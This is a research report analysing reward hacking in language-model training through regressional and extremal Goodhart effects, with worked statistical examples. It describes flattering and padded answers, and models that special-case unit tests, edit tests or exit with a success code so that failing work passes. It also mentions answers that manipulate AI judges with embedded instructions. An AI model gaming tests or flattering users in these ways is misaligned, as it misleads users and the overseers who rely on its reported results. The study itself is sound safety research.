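# Regressional and Extremal Goodhart Effects in Soft and Hard Reward Gaming

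## Two kinds of reward gaming and four ways a measure fails

Reward gaming, more often called reward hacking, occurs when training raises a model's score without a matching gain in the work that the score stands for. Developers of large language models cannot calculate everything they want from a response, so they train on a substitute that a computer can calculate. The goal (V) is what the designer wants, the proxy (U) is the measured reward that training optimizes in its place, and the error (X = U − V) is the difference between them. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to fail once people optimize it. Since 2017 researchers have had a list of four mechanisms by which a measure can fail. Writers on AI safety now use that list to sort cases of reward gaming, though it is less clear that the sorting explains anything.

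### A flattering answer and a special-cased program

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them toward impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In the company's early assessment, these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the flattery.

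Length can drift in the same way. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes models that pad their answers with repetition and elaborate formatting as training goes on, because human raters often take a long answer for a thorough one. A user who asks whether a business plan is sound still gets a reply about the plan, but it is longer and kinder than the plan deserves. Soft gaming means raising the reward through style (length, flattery, confident tone) while still attempting the task.

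The other kind of reward gaming is easiest to see in a small program. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) includes an example task in which a model must write a function that checks whether one list contains another as an unbroken stretch. The prompt shows three tests on the list [2, 4, 3, 5, 7]. The function should return true for [4, 3] and false for [3, 7] and [1, 6]. A correct program compares the shorter list with each stretch of the longer one. A special-cased program returns true if the shorter list is [4, 3] and false otherwise, so it passes all three tests but wrongly returns false for [3, 5]. The prompt also describes an even simpler trick, ending the program with a success code before any test has run.

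In this report, hard gaming means obtaining the reward without doing the task, whether by special-casing the tests or by editing them. Released models do this too. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reports that the model occasionally returned the expected test values directly, or changed the tests to match its code's output. It typically did so after several attempts to solve the task properly had failed, and it often left a code comment marking the special case. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to reward hacking during training.

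### What the two signals return

The flattering update and the special-cased program came from different kinds of reward, which differ in how people build them and what values they return.

A learned reward model is a neural network that gives a response a graded score. To build one, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and have a person or another AI model mark the better one in each pair. They then train the network to score the preferred responses higher. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that a rater prefers response a to response b at 1/(1 + e^−(r_a − r_b)), where r is the score. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of preference, and a lead of three points to 95%. The formula uses only differences between scores, so the scale has no natural zero and no ceiling. The network returns a score for any text, including text unlike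 anything the raters compared. Its training data record which response a rater preferred but not why, so when the more accurate answer is also the longer one, a preference for accuracy looks the same as a preference for length.

Training a language model against such a score is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect preferences and fit the reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's ratings. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

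A programmatic verifier is a program that passes or fails a response. It compares a final answer with a known solution, or runs submitted code against a test suite, and returns 1 or 0. No score lies above a pass, and the special-cased list function earns the same 1 as the genuine one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) calls a response that passes but fails the intended task an accepted error. In its example, taken from earlier work, models had to infer a general rule from labeled examples. The trained models often listed each example's label instead, and the verifier passed them because it checked only the labels.

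The hacked share is the fraction of passed responses that are accepted errors, and it cannot be determined from the reward. Suppose 60 of 100 responses pass and 15 of those are accepted errors. The hacked share is 25%, and 45 responses are correct. If further training raises the passes to 80 and the accepted errors to 40, the average reward rises from 0.6 to 0.8, but the number of correct responses falls from 45 to 40.

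Engineers close as many of these gaps as they can think of. The verifiers in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, run the model's code under an account that cannot read the expected outputs or write to the reward file. Some tasks whose official tests are public also use altered versions of those tests, with answers the model has never seen. One verifier for web-page layout credits an element only if all its layout values are right, because otherwise a program that always printed the most common value would earn a lot of credit.

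Some developers also combine the two signals, so that the reward depends partly on a program's verdict and partly on a learned judgement. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a second model examined every submission that had passed the tests, and any submission it classified as a successful hack received zero reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), an essay on such combinations, predicts that the learned part will catch many blatant hacks that a rigid verifier would pass. It also notes that training will optimize against whatever errors the combined reward still has.

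### Optimization pressure and how to measure it

A flawed proxy does little harm until something optimizes it. For language models there are two standard ways of doing that.

Reinforcement learning changes the model. The training program samples the model's responses to a prompt, scores them with the proxy, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. It then repeats the cycle with new responses from the updated model. A habit that raises the score slightly in one round therefore appears in more of the samples used for the next adjustment.

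Best-of-n doesn't change the model. It samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n means more optimization pressure. Because the method is simple, experimenters use it to study over-optimization without the complications of a training run.

To compare amounts of pressure, researchers measure how far the distribution of outputs has moved from that of the starting model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response drawn from the new distribution, take the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its old one, and average over responses:

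D_KL(π ‖ π₀) = E_{y∼π} [ log π(y) − log π₀(y) ]

Here π is the new distribution and π₀ is the starting one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the starting model special-cases its code in one answer out of a hundred, the smallest move that makes it do so every time is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. If it starts at one answer in a thousand, the smallest move is about 6.9 nats.

For best-of-n the divergence has a closed form as long as no two responses tie. Rank the starting model's responses by proxy score and let u be the fraction of them that a given response beats. Under the starting model u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n samples has density n·u^(n−1) instead, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

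D_KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which comes to about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The cost grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples, so picking the best of a thousand is a less violent intervention than it sounds.

A pass/fail verifier gives every passing response the same score, so best-of-n selects a passing response if there is one, without regard to whether it is hacked. On any single prompt, the hacked share of the selected passes is therefore the same as among the starting model's passes. Reinforcement learning can change that share. Moya and colleagues show that training on a verifier's reward, in an idealized version without sampling noise, guarantees that the pass rate does not fall, but the hacked share may rise, fall or stay the same.

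Developers also use KL divergence to limit how far optimization moves a model from its starting point. The standard training objective is the expected reward minus β times the divergence, so a larger β penalizes movement more heavily. However, equal divergence does not mean equal pressure on the proxy across methods. Gao and colleagues' *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* measures distance as the square root of KL divergence and finds that reinforcement learning tends to move further from the starting model than best-of-n for the same effect, both while optimization is still helping and after it has begun to hurt.

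### Goodhart's law and Garrabrant's four mechanisms

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Neither version explains why this happens.

In a post of 30 December 2017, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed four reasons why a measure fails. He and David Manheim explained them at more length in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper*, repeats basketball examples from the discussion of the post.

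- Regressional Goodhart: selecting for a high proxy also selects for error, so the goal falls short of the proxy. Height really does help in basketball, but the best player at the time stood 6'3", and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good.
- Extremal Goodhart: optimization leads into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. The tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 8'11" because of a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk.
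- Causal Goodhart: an intervention raises the proxy by a path that does not run through the goal. Someone who wants to be taller, and has noticed that good basketball players are tall, takes up basketball.
- Adversarial Goodhart: an agent with a different goal exploits the proxy. Players who hope for a professional contract lie about their height.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that the mechanisms often occur together. They also distinguish regressional and extremal effects, which need only selection (a choice among states according to their score), from causal effects, which need someone to act on the system and change it. Best-of-n is selection in this sense. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify, since each round selects among responses and then alters the model that produces them.

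### The claim under examination

The two kinds of reward gaming seem to match some of the four mechanisms. Soft gaming looks regressional. Length and warmth correlate imperfectly with quality across ordinary answers, so selecting for a high score also favours some length and warmth that don't add quality. Hard gaming could be extremal, because a program that looks up its answers falls outside the population of programs in which passing the tests was good evidence of working code. It could also be adversarial, because a model that edits the tests resembles the player who lies about his height.

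This match rests on resemblance, and the same behaviour can resemble different mechanisms depending on how it is described. Wang and colleagues make a distinction close to the one between soft and hard gaming, with a scale that runs from exploiting surface features, such as length and agreement, to exploiting the environment, such as by rewriting tests. Yet they attribute both ends of the scale to the loss of information when a rich goal is reduced to a simple score. They also hold that strong optimization pushes a model toward outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial correlates of quality dominate the score. This is close to the extremal mechanism, and it covers padding and flattery. The adversarial label has a similar difficulty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* grants that the model can be framed as an adversary of its evaluator, but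 adds that in another sense this is the old problem of a system maximizing an imperfect reward.

"Soft" and "hard" describe behaviour, not the categories in Garrabrant's taxonomy or the two kinds of signal. Wang and colleagues describe responses that manipulate an AI judge with embedded instructions and win approval whatever the quality of the work, which is hard gaming of a learned signal. Most experiments, however, study soft gaming with a learned signal and hard gaming with a pass/fail check. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), for example, studies flattery and length in training on human preferences, and special-casing in tasks with unit tests. Comparing soft and hard gaming on such data also means comparing a graded score with a pass/fail check, so a difference in results could come from the behaviour or the signal.

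### Three tests of an explanation

An accurate label for a failure can add nothing to a description of it. Three tests distinguish labels that explain a failure from labels that only rename it, and a label could pass one test and fail the others.

It should be possible to assign the label before the outcome is known, using only how the signal works and what the starting model's responses look like. The GPT-4o update shows how hard this is. Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good and the users in its trial seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Anyone trying to classify the coming failure as regressional or extremal would have had only the reward signals and a few such impressions to use.

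The label should also let us predict how the goal changes as optimization increases. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest regressional model, stricter selection on the proxy still raises the expected goal, but by less than the proxy rises. Under an extremal effect, the goal can rise and then fall. An experimenter with a trusted measure of quality can distinguish the two by plotting V against n or against KL divergence. The prediction needs more care for verifiers. A reward that never exceeds 1 has no extreme values in the ordinary sense, so anyone who applies the extremal label has to say what has become extreme instead.

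Last, the label should predict which remedy works. Developers can increase the penalty for moving away from the starting model, retrain the reward model on better comparisons, hide or alter the tests, or pay people to audit responses that passed. If the labels are useful, knowing that a case is regressional rather than extremal should change which remedy a developer tries first, and that choice should work better than one based on a plain description such as "the answers are getting longer" or "the code returns the tested values".

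## Regressional Goodhart: selecting error along with quality

Regressional Goodhart is the easiest of the four mechanisms to turn into a prediction because it can be modeled as a simple sum, U = V + X, where U is the proxy score, V is the response's quality, and X is the proxy's error. The standard model assumes that V and X are independent, so a response's quality gives no information about how far the proxy overrates it. Selecting for high U then favors both better responses and responses the proxy overrates, in a mix that depends largely on how often large errors occur.

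### Normal error

Suppose V and X both follow normal distributions with mean zero. The expected quality at a given score u is then a straight line through the origin, b·u. The slope b has to leave the remainder V − bU uncorrelated with U, which gives b = Cov(V, U)/Var(U). Independence makes Cov(V, U) equal to Var(V), and makes Var(U) equal to Var(V) + Var(X). So

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

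If quality and error have the same variance, a response that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and error accounts for the other 2 points on average. If quality has four times the variance of the error, the expected quality is 0.8 of the score, or 3.2.

The fraction doesn't depend on u, so each extra point of score brings the same extra quality. If Var(V) = 4 and Var(X) = 1, the best of 16 responses has an expected score of about 3.95, of which 3.16 is quality and 0.79 is error. The best of 1,000 has an expected score of about 7.25, with 5.80 from quality and 1.45 from error. The shortfall nearly doubles, but the response is much better. A developer who took the score at face value would overestimate the response's quality, but would have no reason to select less.

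El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the same model to study how well the proxy still correlates with the goal among the top-scoring fraction α. With normal error, the correlation falls to zero as α shrinks, because the selected scores are close together while their errors still vary. It falls very slowly, though, and the proxy stays informative as long as α is larger than roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε² is Var(X)/Var(V). If the error has a sixteenth of the goal's variance, this threshold is about one response in 3,000. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign because the average quality of the selected responses keeps rising even when the proxy can no longer rank them.

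### Light and heavy tails

The normal distribution makes large errors extraordinarily rare. An error of more than four standard deviations turns up about once in 32,000 draws, and one of more than eight about once in 10¹⁵. A heavy-tailed error has large values that thin out more slowly than any exponential. In symbols, for every s > 0,

e^(sx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a parameter θ to describe how heavy a tail is, where the tail shrinks like exp(−x^θ). The normal distribution has θ = 2, the exponential has θ = 1, and heavy tails have θ below 1. The largest of n such errors grows like (log n)^(1/θ). For n = 1,000, ignoring constants, that is 2.6 for θ = 2, 6.9 for θ = 1 and 48 for θ = 1/2.

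If we keep every response with U ≥ t, the tail of the error distribution determines how strongly selection favors quality. A response of quality v passes if its error X is at least t − v, so selection weights that quality by P(X ≥ t − v). A response one point better can pass with an error one point smaller. With normal error and a high threshold, the smaller error is far more common, so better responses dominate. With exponential error, the better response is more likely to pass by a fixed ratio, however high the threshold. With heavy-tailed error, that ratio approaches 1 as the threshold rises, so being better hardly helps.

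Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what happens at the two ends. Their light-tailed theorem assumes independence, a goal with a finite mean and no upper bound, and an error for which P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) → 0. Then

E[V | U > t] → ∞ as t → ∞

For any quality level c, the proof compares responses below c with responses above c + 1. To score above t, a response in the worse group needs an error greater than t − c, while an error of t − c − 1 is enough for one in the better group. Under the assumption, the larger error becomes vanishingly rare relative to the smaller one as t grows. Expected quality therefore eventually exceeds every c.

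Their heavy-tailed theorem also assumes independence and a goal with a finite mean, along with two conditions on the tails. The error must be subexponential, meaning that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a large x about twice as often as one error does. (A large total then nearly always comes from one large error.) The goal's tail must also be lighter than the error's by more than a linear factor: t^p · P(V > t)/P(X > t) → 0 for some p > 1. Then

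E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

so extreme selection leaves the goal where it started. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Their proof divides responses by quality. Very bad responses are too rare to matter, and so are responses good enough to reach the threshold almost unaided. Passing with a moderately high quality and a moderately large error is less likely than passing on one huge error. That leaves the ordinary responses, and across their range the error's tail is so flat that selection barely changes the distribution of quality.

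Exponential error lies on the boundary. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the error averages 0.2, the expected goal under their formula rises from 0.5 to about 0.81 and stays there. They call this weak Goodhart because further selection neither helps nor harms. When the error instead follows a power law, they find strong Goodhart. The expected goal rises at first, but then the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers, and the expected goal falls back to its starting value. The correlation turns negative because the larger the error needed to pass the threshold, the more a power-law error tends to exceed that minimum. Worse responses need larger errors to pass, so those that do pass tend to have higher scores.

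Even mild selection can be counterproductive. As a rough guide, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that this may happen when the selected fraction is smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal before selection. By this guide, a correlation of 0.9 would justify keeping no fewer than the top 49%, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The guide is too pessimistic when the goal also has a heavy tail. In one of their examples with two power laws, the harm begins only when the selected fraction is about one response in four million.

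Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n for n up to 65,536, mostly with the earlier example's variances of 4 for quality and 1 for error. With normal error, quality rose throughout. In five of the six combinations with heavy-tailed lognormal or Student-t error, quality rose and then began to decline at an n of around 100 or 1,000. With Lévy error, which has an even heavier tail, quality never rose significantly above zero.

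### A one-in-a-thousand error

Even a simple error distribution can cause a collapse. Let V be standard normal, and let X be 0 except for an independent 1-in-1,000 chance that it is 10. An error of 10 could represent a response that happens to trigger a fault in the grader. Before selection, the correlation between the proxy and the goal is 0.95.

| Responses kept | Share of all responses | Share of those kept that carry the error | Expected V |
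| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all | 100% | 0.1% | 0 |
| U ≥ 2 | 2.4% | 4% | 2.27 |
| U ≥ 3 | 0.23% | 43% | 1.89 |
| U ≥ 4 | 0.10% | 97% | 0.13 |
| U ≥ 10 | 0.05% | 100% | 0.80 |
| U ≥ 12 | 0.002% | 100% | 2.37 |

The expected V of responses that pass a threshold t is [0.999·φ(t) + 0.001·φ(t − 10)] divided by [0.999·P(V ≥ t) + 0.001·P(V ≥ t − 10)], where φ is the standard normal density. At a threshold of 4, about 3 in 100,000 responses have V of at least 4, while the fault affects 100 in 100,000. Almost all responses that pass are therefore ordinary ones whose scores the fault raised.

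The last two rows show that the limit theorems are of little help in practice. The error never exceeds 10, so it is light-tailed, and the goal does grow without bound in the limit. But the goal starts to recover only once the threshold is high enough to select among the faulty responses, and finding one response with U ≥ 12 takes about 44,000 samples. V falls less under best-of-n, which picks the best response when several carry the error. Its expected V is about 2.27 at n = 100 and 1.37 at n = 1,000.

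This is still regressional Goodhart, since the population and the error stay fixed and only the strictness of selection changes. But the example also fits the usual description of extremal Goodhart, because a score of 2 means a quality of 2, while a score of 10 means a quality of about 0. A plot of V that rises and then falls is therefore not enough to distinguish the two mechanisms. Regressional Goodhart also isn't limited to gentle drifts like length and flattery. A special-cased program is rare at first and earns full marks when it appears, so it is much more like the error in this example than like normal noise.

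### The floor under independent error

However bad the tail, independent error cannot make selection worse than choosing at random. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a blog post that contains the two limit proofs as well, gives a short argument. Fix the error at some value x. Responses with that error pass if V ≥ t − x. This cut removes only the lowest qualities, so the survivors' average is at least as high as the average before the cut, and by independence the average before the cut is E[V] whatever x is. Averaging over the errors among the selected responses gives

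E[V | U ≥ t] ≥ E[V]

The argument extends to any rule, such as best-of-n, under which a higher score never lowers the chance of selection. If error is independent of quality, a better response is then at least as likely to be selected as a worse one, so selection cannot lower the average quality. Picking only responses with one particular score can lower it, because that rule rejects higher scores. In the example above, nearly every response that scores exactly 8 has a quality of −2 and an error of 10.

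The floor is the average quality of the candidates, which may be lower than the quality of what a developer already has. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses a loop that tests proposed changes in each generation and adopts one if it appears to improve the score. If every proposal makes performance slightly worse, some will still be adopted because of noise in the test, so true performance drifts down even though every adopted change appeared to improve the score. Testing more proposals speeds up the drift, and a larger test set slows it. The paper classes this as regressional Goodhart. The floor still holds, because each adopted change is exactly as good as the average proposal, which is worse than changing nothing.

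### When the error depends on quality

If the error is not independent of quality, selection can lower average quality below its starting value, even when the error is normal and averages zero at every level of quality. Suppose half of all responses are good (V = 1) with an error of standard deviation 1, and half are bad (V = −1) with an error of standard deviation 2. The average quality is 0. Keeping only responses with U ≥ 1 raises it to 0.52. At U ≥ 3 it is back to 0, because a good response needs an error of at least 2 and a bad one at least 4, both two standard deviations. At U ≥ 4 it is −0.64, and it approaches −1 as selection gets stricter.

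In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for goals with an upper and lower limit. If the error is normally distributed but its spread varies with quality, then as n grows, best-of-n converges on whichever quality has the widest spread. In one of their simulations, best-of-n eventually reduced quality even though the proxy ranked 83% of response pairs correctly. A learned reward model could have this defect if it scores poor answers less consistently than good ones, and its pairwise accuracy would not reveal it.

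If the error depends on quality and the goal has no lower limit, selection can do unlimited damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every quality, but a heavier tail for worse responses. As selection tightens, expected V goes to minus infinity. They explain that selection favours the qualities with the heaviest error tails, so the result depends on whether those qualities are high or low.

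The 2025 formalization by Majka and El-Mhamdi takes two specific kinds of dependence and calculates the result. In the first, V and X are jointly normal with covariance c. The shrinkage formula becomes, for large t,

E[V | U > t] ≈ t · (Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c)

They assume that Var(V) is greater than Var(X), which keeps the slope positive, and conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both tails are light. This conclusion doesn't hold in every light-tailed case. With Var(V) = 1, Var(X) = 4 and c = −1.5, the slope is −0.25, so the goal falls steadily as the score rises. The example with good and bad responses also has light tails, and there the goal ends at its minimum.

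In the other case, V is exponential with mean 1, and a low V makes a large error more likely. Selection then drives V toward 0, its lowest possible value, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. The expected value of V shrinks like 1/t^(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter tail. The link between error and quality therefore matters as well as the tail, because it can reverse the tail's effect.

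El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a Goodhart effect "strong" when stricter selection harms the goal, even if the goal only falls from its peak back to its starting value. Majka and El-Mhamdi, however, call that case "weak" and reserve "strong" for a goal driven to its minimum.

### Three signatures

With a trusted measure of V, an experimenter who increases selection on U could see any of three patterns.

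- V keeps rising, by less than U does. Independent light-tailed error predicts this. With exponential error the rise levels off at a plateau if the goal has an upper limit.
- V rises and then returns to its starting value. Independent error predicts this if it is sufficiently heavy-tailed. A rare, large error can produce nearly the same curve over the range that anyone can afford to test.
- V falls below its starting value. Independent error cannot produce this, so the error must depend on quality, or the optimization must be doing something other than favouring higher scores within a fixed population.

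Only a fall in average true quality below its starting level rules out independent error. Dependent error can also produce a steady rise, as the jointly normal case shows, or a rise followed by a partial fall.

An experiment that stops at a small n can also miss the change in pattern. Gui and colleagues show that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect on best-of-n until n approaches 1/δ. In the one-in-a-thousand example, a best-of-16 test would include a faulty response only 1.6% of the time. They also simulated Student-t errors, whose tails get lighter as their degrees-of-freedom parameter increases. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, quality had started to fall by n = 512 in every simulated case. With 30, it was still rising at n = 512, although by their theorem it must eventually return to its starting value.

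### Objections to the model

The least plausible assumption is that error is independent of quality. Ambitious answers may vary more in quality and also be harder to judge, and padding can raise the score while making the answer worse. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence "seems to be violated in practice". The open reward models they tested looked light-tailed, and they suspect that dependence explains why Gao and colleagues still saw quality decline under optimization.

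Kwa and colleagues also warn that expected V can stop growing even when the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every quality. In their counterexample, V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. Because responses outside that band have no error, only mediocre ones can reach extreme scores by luck. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of expected V as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1, because the better responses within the band still have an advantage. Either way, expected V does not grow without limit, as it would with independent normal error.

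Another objection is that training differs from selection. Conditioning on U ≥ t reweights responses that the starting model already gives. Reinforcement learning adjusts parameters that many responses share, so rewarding one answer can make others more likely, including some that would have scored badly. The floor doesn't cover this effect. Kwa and colleagues reply that they consider training with a KL penalty more realistic, and offer conditioning as a second model, which could describe an agent that picks at random among acceptable actions. They prove that the tail of the error matters in both models. But they say the outcome of penalized training depends on the dynamics of the training run, which neither set of theorems describes.

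It is also somewhat unclear what a heavy tail means for a language model. A model with a limited context has finitely many possible outputs, so its errors have a maximum and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues answer that an error is effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over that range.

The choice of units is a harder problem. Gui and colleagues point out that best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so replacing every score U with e^U doesn't change which response is selected, but it can turn a light-tailed score into a heavy-tailed one. The tail of the raw score therefore isn't enough to determine which signature to expect. The signature depends on how quality varies with rank near the top, and measuring that requires responses whose quality someone has checked.

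## Extremal Goodhart: leaving the range where the measure held

The regressional model keeps the population of responses fixed, whereas extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization leads to responses unlike those used to compare the proxy with the goal. A reward model trained on cooking questions may also fail if users start asking legal questions, but that is ordinary distribution shift. It is a Goodhart effect only when optimizing the proxy causes the shift.

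### Model insufficiency and change of regime

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal failures into two subtypes. In the first, model insufficiency, the same relation holds everywhere, but the designer's model of it is too simple. In machine learning this often happens when someone fits a low-degree polynomial to data in which the higher-order terms are too small to notice. Selecting on the fitted formula then favors cases where those terms matter.

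In a change of regime, the relation itself differs beyond some boundary, so even a perfect fit on one side doesn't show what happens on the other. Manheim and Garrabrant give examples from wind measurement. A gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for, so readings near the top of the scale correspond to more damage than the lower readings would suggest. The relation between height and wind speed also changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, but this is a real change in how wind behaves rather than a measurement fault.

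Their simple model of a regime change adds one constant to the proxy up to a boundary a, and another beyond it:

V = U + x if U ≤ a

V = U + y if U > a

With x = 0, y = −5 and a = 10, quality drops from 10 to about 5 as the score passes 10, and returns to 10 only when the score reaches 15. Within each regime, a higher score still means a better response, and a developer who compared proxy and goal on only one side of the threshold would find a perfect correlation.

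### A straight line fitted to a curve

Answer length gives an example of model insufficiency with easy arithmetic. Let L be an answer's length in hundreds of words, and suppose its quality is

V = 4L − L²/2

Added detail helps at first, but padding eventually outweighs it. Suppose also that the developer's data cover only answers of 100 to 300 words, and that the reward model scores length along the straight line through the qualities at those two lengths:

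U = 1.5 + 2L

A least-squares fit over the same range would have the same slope and a slightly higher intercept.

| Length in words | Quality V | Score U | Error U − V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 200 | 6 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| 300 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 400 | 8 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| 600 | 6 | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| 800 | 0 | 17.5 | 17.5 |

The error is (L − 1)(L − 3)/2, which stays within half a point between 100 and 300 words. In that range, the score ranks every pair of answers correctly, and its correlation with quality is 0.99 if the lengths are spread evenly. Quality peaks at 400 words, but the score keeps rising by 2 points for every extra hundred words, so optimizing the score pushes answers past that length. This failure doesn't depend on chance, because length alone determines both the quality and the score.

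Adding longer answers to the training data would not be enough to fix the problem. If the developer adds an 800-word answer to those of 100 and 300 words and fits a straight line again, the slope becomes −0.7 and the reward model scores the shortest answers highest. Fitting a curve to the same three points instead would recover the true relationship.

Whether the failure appears also depends on how far the optimizer can reach. Suppose the starting model's answers average 200 words, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 50. The longest of 1,000 answers would then average about 360 words, still short of the length where quality peaks. An 800-word answer is 12 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-n would never find one in practice, and an experiment using it would show quality rising throughout. Reinforcement learning can reach that length because, as *Scaling laws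 for reward model overoptimization* points out, each step modifies the model produced by the previous step.

The length example adapts one from that paper, in which Gao and colleagues imagine a reward model that has learned to treat longer answers as always better. They also report seeing optimized models in other experiments write very long answers when a short one would have been preferable. The rising part of the curve is realistic too. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often favour more detailed answers, which tend to be longer. The straight line is less realistic. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a measurement in which a reward model's score levelled off beyond roughly 100 tokens (about 75 words), so the example probably exaggerates the pull toward 800 words.

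### The edge of what is possible

In an example from Garrabrant, V rises and then falls as more samples are drawn and the one with the highest U is chosen, without any fitted formula. U and V follow a normal distribution with a positive correlation, but every point outside a large circle around the average is discarded. The circle represents a limit on which combinations of U and V can exist. With a few samples, the one with the highest U also tends to have a high V. But the highest U that the circle allows occurs where V is only average, and with enough samples the chosen one ends up near that point whatever the correlation was.

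For example, if U and V each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the circle has a radius of 4, the expected V peaks at about 2.1 near a score of 2.9. It then falls to 1.7 at a score of 3.5 and 0.7 at 3.9. Without the circle, the expected V at a score of u would be 0.8u, which keeps rising with u. About one point in 1,200 has a score above 2.9, and one in 200,000 has a score above 3.5. Because few points lie near the edge, the correlation across the whole population is still close to 0.8. At the maximum score of 4, V returns to its population average of 0 only because the circle is centred there. If the point with the highest possible score had a V of −3, selecting ever more strongly for score would bring V to −3.

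*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) shows how a limit can also turn a training run away from the goal. The paper describes a policy (the rule by which a system chooses its actions) by how often it takes each action in each situation. The frequencies that some policy can achieve form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and both the proxy and the goal are linear functions of those frequencies. While the policy is inside the polytope, training can move it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. This also improves the goal if the angle between that direction and the one that raises the goal fastest is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, which means it has stopped taking some action, it can raise the proxy further only by moving along the face, and this can lower the goal.

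Optimizing a proxy can first raise the goal and then lower it, as an example with two quantities shows. Suppose a response divides a limited space between substance s and polish p, so that s + p can be at most 11. The goal is V = 2s + p and the proxy is U = s + 2p. Training starts at s = 1 and p = 1, where U and V both equal 3. The proxy rises fastest if p grows twice as fast as s, which leads to s = 4 and p = 7, with U = 18 and V = 15. The space is now full, so the only way to raise U is to replace substance with polish. This ends at s = 0 and p = 11, where U is 22 and V has fallen to 11. The formulas for U and V never change, and neither contains noise. The proxy gave polish too much weight from the start, but V still rose while both s and p could grow.

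Karwowski and colleagues tested for this pattern in 30,400 combinations of rewards and small artificial environments, such as grids and trees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them, and the drop tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the goal. The geometry also predicts that a fall becomes more likely the longer optimization continues, because the path keeps reaching new faces and each turn leaves less of the proxy's original direction. It is unclear how well the 19.3% would carry over to language models, which have far more available actions than these environments. The number of actions significantly affected the size of the drop, but the number of states did not.

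### Interpolation and extrapolation

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. A regressional failure occurs among cases like those already observed, so a developer can measure the error and allow for it. In one of their examples, the goal is normally distributed with variance 1, and the proxy equals the goal plus 10 or minus 10 with equal probability. A score of 9 then almost certainly means a goal value of −1, and a score of −8 almost certainly means a goal value of 2. Someone who knows how the noise is distributed can choose the better response even though its score is 17 points lower.

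In an extremal failure, a correction measured inside the range does not work outside it. In checks on answers of 100 to 300 words, the length score would be accurate to within half a point, but at 800 words it is off by 17.5 points. Demski and Garrabrant accept that a Bayesian estimate could in principle handle this if its prior reflected the possible risks well enough. But they doubt that any prior can be trusted on proposals that an optimizer has selected for scoring well under that same prior.

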